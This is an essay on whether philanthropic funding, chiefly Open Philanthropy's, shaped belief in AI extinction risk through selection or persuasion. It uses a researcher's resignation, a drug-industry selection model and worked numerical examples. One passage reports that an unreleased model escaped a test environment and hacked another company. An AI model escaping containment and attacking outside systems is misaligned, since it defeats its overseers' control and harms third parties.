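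Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and once directed research at the Singularity Institute, disagreed. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had made up his mind before joining the companies and then chose his moment to speak. He did not doubt that Coxon's fear was sincere, but he complained that the press had the order of events backward.

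Goertzel had two main pieces of evidence. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London residence and self-described college for people who want to change politics. Newspeak House has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. Good Ventures gave Coxon $20,159 in 2022 through a scholarship program for people interested in the long-term future, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of tax filings. Goertzel called the exact figure "online gossip", because the records for individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

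Coxon does not seem to have answered Goertzel directly. Two days after Goertzel's post, the Wall Street Journal published a profile of Coxon based partly on interviews with him. The profile, which ChinaTechNews's *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) summarizes at length, supports Goertzel on several points. Coxon came across *Superintelligence* at school. After Cambridge he joined London's rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and he still identifies with their way of thinking. Before he resigned, he took a walk in Berkeley with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague who now publishes forecasts about AI, and Kokotajlo urged him toward the decision.

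The rest of the profile fits Goertzel's account badly. Coxon traded commodities before going into AI. At OpenAI he worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its ability, which is an odd choice for someone who joined to slow AI development. When members of OpenAI's safety team began to leave, he noticed but wasn't alarmed, because he assumed governments would step in if necessary.

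*AI 멸망론 불지른 콕슨…'알파고 쇼크' 지켜본 27살 수학천재* (권, 2026), an article from the South Korean news agency Yonhap, reports other details from the profile. A friend had tried to convince Coxon that his pretraining work could endanger the world, but he continued. He was not a leading figure among San Francisco's safety advocates, and his friends had not expected him to quit over ethics. According to Yonhap, he became seriously interested in safety when Mythos, an Anthropic model with expert-level hacking skills, arrived.

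(The two summaries don't count as two witnesses. Both rely on the Journal, and the Journal relied partly on Coxon's own memory.)

Coxon says a series of events in the summer of 2026 finally moved him. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic reported similar incidents soon after, and in late August the research organization METR revealed that the OpenAI episode was worse than people had thought. Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this would feel like being "complicit in the race".

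Coxon had known the argument for about ten years, so he did not discover the danger at work. But for most of that time he behaved as if he thought the problem could wait. Both popular versions of the story therefore seem wrong, or at least too simple. Bengio's history is similar, except that he was a senior professor when he first met the idea and Coxon was a schoolboy.

A scholarship in 2022 can't explain why Coxon read Bostrom as a teenager, and it would be surprising if $20,159 had produced a conviction that lay dormant through three years of building more powerful models. The scholarship may have kept him in touch with people who shared the worry, and so may Open Philanthropy's grants for other people's work. Kokotajlo, for example, had worked at AI Impacts, which Open Philanthropy funded. If the scholarship record is right, Coxon was not financially independent of Open Philanthropy,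 and given the people he associated with, his ideas were probably only partly independent.

Three of Coxon's six teammates at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, went on to work at AI companies. One of them, Joe Benton, left Anthropic's safety team in August with a public warning much like Coxon's. The two resignations came within two months, but the second adds much less evidence than the first because the two men had known each other since their teens and had been watching the same company through the same summer.

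Goertzel's larger charge was about publicity, and others have taken it further. Wang (2026) alleged in *INVESTIGATION*, a Stanford Review article, that effective altruists had made a premeditated effort to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown, using a network of political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits. Safety advocates did help spread Coxon's post, which he had published to fewer than a hundred followers.

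People can coordinate their actions without having got their beliefs from one another. When a trade union coordinates a strike, we don't usually conclude that the union made the workers unhappy with their pay. Evidence that Coxon's allies planned the publicity would help explain why 100 million people saw his post, but it would explain very little about why he wrote it.

### Does it matter where a belief came from?

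The discussion so far has been about what caused these beliefs. Whether they are true is a separate question, because a paid advocate can be right and someone can arrive at a false belief entirely by herself. Both sides tend to confuse the two questions. Critics treat the fear as discredited when they trace it to a grant, and defenders treat it as confirmed when they find a believer without one.

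The origin of a belief is sometimes a good reason to doubt it. In *You Just Believe That Because…*, Roger White (2010) examined several explanations of why this might be so and found that learning a belief's origin gives less reason to doubt it than people usually suppose. True beliefs have causes too, so pointing to a cause is not enough to discredit a belief.

Katia Vavova (2018) argued for a more positive rule in *Irrelevant Influences*: we should lower our confidence in a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't assume what is in dispute. Learning that something irrelevant influenced us may or may not give us such a reason, depending on what else we know about the influence.

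Marta, the invented engineer, learned about AI risk on a course that Open Philanthropy paid for. If the course would persuade 60% of its students whether the danger were serious or negligible, because the teachers would make the same confident case either way, then the fact that she was persuaded is no evidence that the danger is serious. If it would persuade 60% when the danger is serious but only 20% when it is negligible, because students would notice the weak arguments, then she is three times as likely to be persuaded when the danger is serious. Starting from even odds, she should be 75% confident that it is. The funding is the same in both cases, so finding the grant doesn't tell her which kind of course she took.

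Marta has some grounds for suspicion. Open Philanthropy wanted more people to work on AI risk, and a course with that aim may leave out the best objections. But Open Philanthropy has also paid people who disagree with it. Under Vavova's rule, Marta should probably lower her confidence a little and read the critics she has missed. She can't restore that confidence by reasoning that the course must have been reliable because AI is dangerous, since that assumes what she is trying to check.

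Marta is also in a better position than someone who learned only the conclusion. She can look for a weak step in Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and whether each step follows doesn't depend on who paid her teacher. Origins matter far more for people who believe in AI risk mainly because so many experts do. Karnofsky was partly like this, and so are most of the people who read about Coxon in September. Their evidence is the list of names, so if the ten names on it amount to only two independent sources, they should be correspondingly less confident.

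A critic who discounts Marta's fear because of the grant behind it should also discount much of the AI industry's optimism. Yann LeCun, for example, dismissed the danger while Meta paid him. The AI companies have much more money than Open Philanthropy, and their employees also learn from colleagues, share evidence and repeat one another's arguments.

If Goertzel is right about everything, Coxon's resignation is poor evidence that working in an AI lab frightens people who had no fears before. Goertzel being right would not change what happened in July, since the companies disclosed those incidents themselves and Coxon was only one of the people who read about them.

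## Can a funder tilt a field without changing anyone's mind?

Muehlhauser, Krueger and Russell all worried about AI before Open Philanthropy paid them, so people who argue that such concern arose independently of its funding count them as evidence against its influence. Critics' best answer is that the money tilted the field through selection, by giving people like these three more posts and more influence.

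### How industrial selection works

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, worked out the mechanism from a medical disaster. Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, so cardiologists hoped that drugs that suppress arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could also threaten survival, and his group tested them by counting deaths. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Winkle, counted irregular heartbeats instead. Their tests took days or weeks rather than years and made the drugs look good.

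Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure, and they arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after he took company money. But well-funded researchers published more and gained influence, and people without company money began using the quick measure too. In 1989 a randomized trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. The drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

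Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to check that this could happen even if funding had no effect on anyone's judgment:

1. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. No treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the drug 45%, but the researchers don't know this.
2. Each researcher's methods distort the results slightly. One researcher might see the drug succeed 52% of the time and another 41%.
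3. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option she thinks is better. She then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the researchers she is in contact with.
4. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods make the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is.
5. Occasionally a researcher leaves. The newcomer who replaces her copies the methods of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy one who runs many trials.

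Suppose all 20 researchers run 75 trials each, and the company pays four of them to run 100 more each. Those four run 4 × 175 = 700 of the 1,900 trials. They are a fifth of the researchers but produce 37% of the evidence and have a 37% chance of training the next newcomer.

In the simulations, even 20 extra trials per funded researcher made the group noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and 100 extra trials made it less likely still. The company had no effect when all the researchers used the same methods, because it then had nobody to favor.

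A public funder that rewarded productivity made things worse. For example, if it supported everyone who ran more than 75 trials, a researcher who would run 60 on her own but 80 with the company's help would get both grants. Public money helped only when the funder ignored company-funded trials.

People in this model do change their minds. They learn from skewed evidence, and newcomers copy their teachers. But receiving money never biases anyone's judgment. The model therefore shows that a field can shift without anyone being corrupt, which is a weaker result than showing that it can shift without anyone being persuaded.

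Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company knows in advance whose methods will favor it. They instead modeled a company that had to learn this by funding some of 100 scientists and watching their results. The company could still pull the field toward the wrong answer if the scientists' methods varied enough. The objection matters less for AI, since a grantmaker can read what an applicant has written about extinction.

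The dispute over AI risk is also more about arguments than repeated trials. In *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, Schöppl modeled scientists exchanging arguments and again found industry influence to be a plausible threat, although the industry tactics in that model were misdirecting research and hiding results.

### A field of 1,000 people

Imagine an AI field of 1,000 people, of whom 50, or 5%, are worried about AI risk. A funder adds 40 posts a year for ten years, and outsiders who are already worried fill all of them. Nobody leaves and nobody changes her mind. The worried share is then:

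(50 + 400) / (1,000 + 400) ≈ 32%

All 450 worried people were convinced before the funder paid them, so interviewing them would not turn up anyone whom the money had persuaded. But if the new posts had gone to people with the same mix of views as the original field, the share of worried people would still be 5%.

The effect depends heavily on the size of the field. AI Impacts invited roughly 18,500 researchers to its 2023 survey. If 5% of a field that large were worried, the same 400 posts would raise the share only to about 7%, a change that would be easy to miss in a survey with a 15% response rate. So the flat survey results since 2016 are good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not transform opinion across machine learning, but they are weak evidence about small fields such as AI safety research or AI policy in Washington, where most of its AI money went.

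The next generation could shift further. Suppose each of the 400 funded people trains two students and everyone else trains one. Then 850 of the 1,800 students, or 47%, have a worried teacher. If students tend to adopt their teachers' views, the funder has indirectly paid for some persuasion.

The comparison with the heart drugs is limited because Holman and Bruner assumed that the sponsor's preferred answer was wrong, and nobody can assume that about AI. If the danger is real, the same process would move a field that neglects it closer to the truth. Cardiologists eventually found their mistake by counting deaths in a trial that some company-funded researchers helped lead. But no trial can settle whether future AI will kill everyone, so a field that selection has tilted in either direction may stay tilted for much longer.

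### Student groups, Horizon and the extinction statement

Open Philanthropy openly set out to increase the number of people working on AI risk. According to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), AI safety groups appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in a year and a half, and Open Philanthropy's university fellowship paid many of the students who led them. The groups taught machine learning and helped members find jobs at AI start-ups and safety nonprofits.

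For the leaders, this was probably selection, because a student is unlikely to apply to run an AI safety group unless she already cares about the subject. For a first-year student who came to learn machine learning, it may have been persuasion. If the group convinces her at 19 and she applies for a research grant at 23, the grantmaker will see an applicant who was already worried. Later grants can then look like pure selection even though an earlier grant helped produce her belief.

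The Horizon fellowships were higher on the same ladder. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices.

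That denial fits poorly with the 2022 document that invited candidates who shared the funder's interests. But even a program with no screening can tilt a field, because applicants select themselves. If 10% of qualified people are worried about AI risk and they are five times as likely to apply as the others, they will make up 36% of applicants. Choosing fellows by lottery would, on average, preserve that share, which is more than three times the share among qualified people.

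Showing that the fellows changed anything is harder. Young's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy, and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Zwetsloot argued that Congress needs technical staff so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower it. Other programs, such as TechCongress, also place technologists there. Comparing their fellows' views with those of Horizon's fellows would be an easy way to test whether Horizon selects people who already hold certain views, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

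The 2023 extinction statement is an example of selecting a message. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority alongside other societal-scale ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who took no money from Open Philanthropy until 2026, signed it. His opinion was his own, but the Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, was an Open Philanthropy grantee. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy listed the statement among the important developments in which its funding had played a "(sometimes modest) role".

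Hinton had other fears about AI, including what governments would do with it, but the statement gave a much larger audience to the fear he shared with the funder. It did not misrepresent him, since he chose to sign it. Open Philanthropy's contribution may still have been small. The Future of Life Institute, which got most of its money from Buterin, had organized a more demanding letter two months earlier, so somebody would probably have collected these signatures anyway.

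### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is the most direct study of how this field reproduces itself. It examines online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge, and that recruitment and research there reinforced each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and uses it to warn about intellectual monoculture and heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

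Shazeda Ahmed, the lead researcher, said in an interview for Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that recruits came mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. She said they read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she told Hendrix (2024) that some professors had used grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to get a semester free of teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the money.

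These observations don't all point to selection. The paper opens with an example of persuasion, in which an imagined student with a general interest in the ethics of technology joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and decides to make AI risk her career. The professors fit neither pattern, because they seem to have supplied research without holding the conviction before or after.

The study helps show how people enter the community, but not how many of them changed their minds because of the money. It did not measure what members believed before they joined, and by design it left parallel communities, such as AI ethics, largely unexplored. It also started from Bankman-Fried's spending rather than Open Philanthropy's.

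It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors wanted work on power in AI. They told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers, partly because earlier reviewers had found some of this work too negative. Sympathetic reviewers may be less likely to ask for a comparison group. An editor who gathers like-minded authors also does, on a small scale, what Holman and Bruner describe.

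### Three replies

Defenders can point out that selection only works if enough people already hold the belief. In the worked example, the funder has to find 400 worried people outside the field. If 5% of suitable outsiders are worried, the funder has to find every worried person in a pool of 8,000. A critic who relies on selection alone therefore concedes that hundreds of people had reached the belief without being paid for it, which is most of what defenders meant to show with the independence reply.

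But the funder may have enlarged that supply itself. Better AI systems have probably frightened many people without a grantmaker's help, but others may have become interested because the field now offered careers or because a campus group reached them first.

The result also depends on how much money others put into the field. If AI companies hired 1,000 more people over the same ten years, and only 5% of them were worried, the worried share in the example would end at 21% instead of 32%.

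Another reply is that a funder may be selecting for good judgment, and that many of its grantees worry about AI because people with good judgment tend to. A medical charity that funds only researchers who accept the germ theory of disease is not distorting medicine. Open Philanthropy did fund some people who disagreed with it, as its essay prize shows. But "good judgment" is a dangerous criterion when nobody can yet check the answers, because people who share your conclusions will usually seem to reason well.

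The former head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained that the big AI safety funders use no formal criteria for most governance grants, and that almost none of their grantmakers have worked at a traditional foundation. He was not a neutral observer, since he had struggled to meet donors' unstated expectations himself. Still, without formal criteria, an outsider can't tell whether a skeptic was turned down because of a weak proposal or because of her skepticism.

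The third reply comes from people the funder apparently stopped supporting. After a round of funding cuts, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained that almost nobody he credited with creating the field could still get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they considered most important. His list included Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He thought the funder avoided anyone who might say something embarrassing, oppose it politically or strain Moskovitz's relationships.

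Habryka said his account was partly speculation and named Carl Shulman as a likely exception. He believed Open Philanthropy would no longer fund his own organization, among others. Nearly everyone on his list had apparently received Open Philanthropy money, directly or indirectly, as recently as 2022. Moskovitz's 2026 gift to MIRI suggests that groups that lost the grantmaker's support could still sometimes get money from him.

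If Habryka is broadly right, Open Philanthropy chose among believers as well as choosing believers over skeptics, and it dropped the most alarmed people. That counts against the idea that it wanted as much alarm as possible. Another participant in the same discussion said it had even tried to restrain people who wanted to explain the risk bluntly to policymakers, because it considered them the wrong messengers.

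But this is only a partial defense. Morganroth was useful to the drug companies because he was respectable. A funder that passes over the most abrasive believers and supports the most presentable ones could tilt a field further than one that funds them all. The complaint is therefore weak evidence against selection, and fairly good evidence that the selection was strong.

People may also adjust what they say because they anticipate how funders will react. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp lost friends and mentors in disputes over their critique of existential risk research, including disputes about whether effective altruist funders would turn against them and their institutions, but they published it anyway. A researcher who kept quiet in that position would have made the field sound more unanimous than it was, without changing her mind or her job.

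### Telling selection from persuasion

In the worked example, the field would also end up 32% worried if the funder had hired 400 people with no opinion and all of them had become worried afterward. The final totals therefore can't show whether the funding changed anyone's mind. Answering that requires data on what people believed before they were funded and what similar people who weren't funded came to believe.

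A training program for AI safety researchers could supply both, provided it has to turn some good applicants away. Outside researchers would ask all applicants for their views before the decisions, and again two years later. They would then compare the people who barely got in with those who barely missed, because the two groups should be nearly alike. The results might look like this:

| Invented example | Worried when applying | Worried two years later |
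|---|---|---|
| Narrowly accepted | 60% | 80% |
| Narrowly refused | 60% | 65% |

The refused group became slightly more worried without the program, so about 5 points of the accepted group's 20-point increase would probably have happened anyway. The other 15 points are the program's persuasive effect. The gap between the applicants' initial 60% and the wider field's 5% comes from selection. The accepted and refused groups started out equally worried, so most of that selection came from who chose to apply. If accepted applicants as a whole had been much more worried than refused ones of similar ability, the program would have been selecting for worry too.

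The comparison would be imperfect because some refused applicants would find another funder, and applicants might exaggerate their worry if they suspected that the program would see their answers. It would also miss the campus groups, which reach students years before they apply for anything. To measure the groups' effect, a funder could randomly choose which interested campuses get a paid organizer first, and survey new students at all of them.

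A lottery among good proposals would make the evidence even cleaner, because only chance would separate the winners from the losers. It might also reduce the tilt. When Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto added a funder that chose scientists at random, it became much harder for the company to pull the field toward the wrong answer. They note that most proposed funding lotteries would first screen out weak applications.

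Applications for past grants could show what people claimed to believe when they applied. But applicants have a reason to sound worried about AI, so essays and posts they wrote before they knew about the grant would be a better guide to their beliefs.
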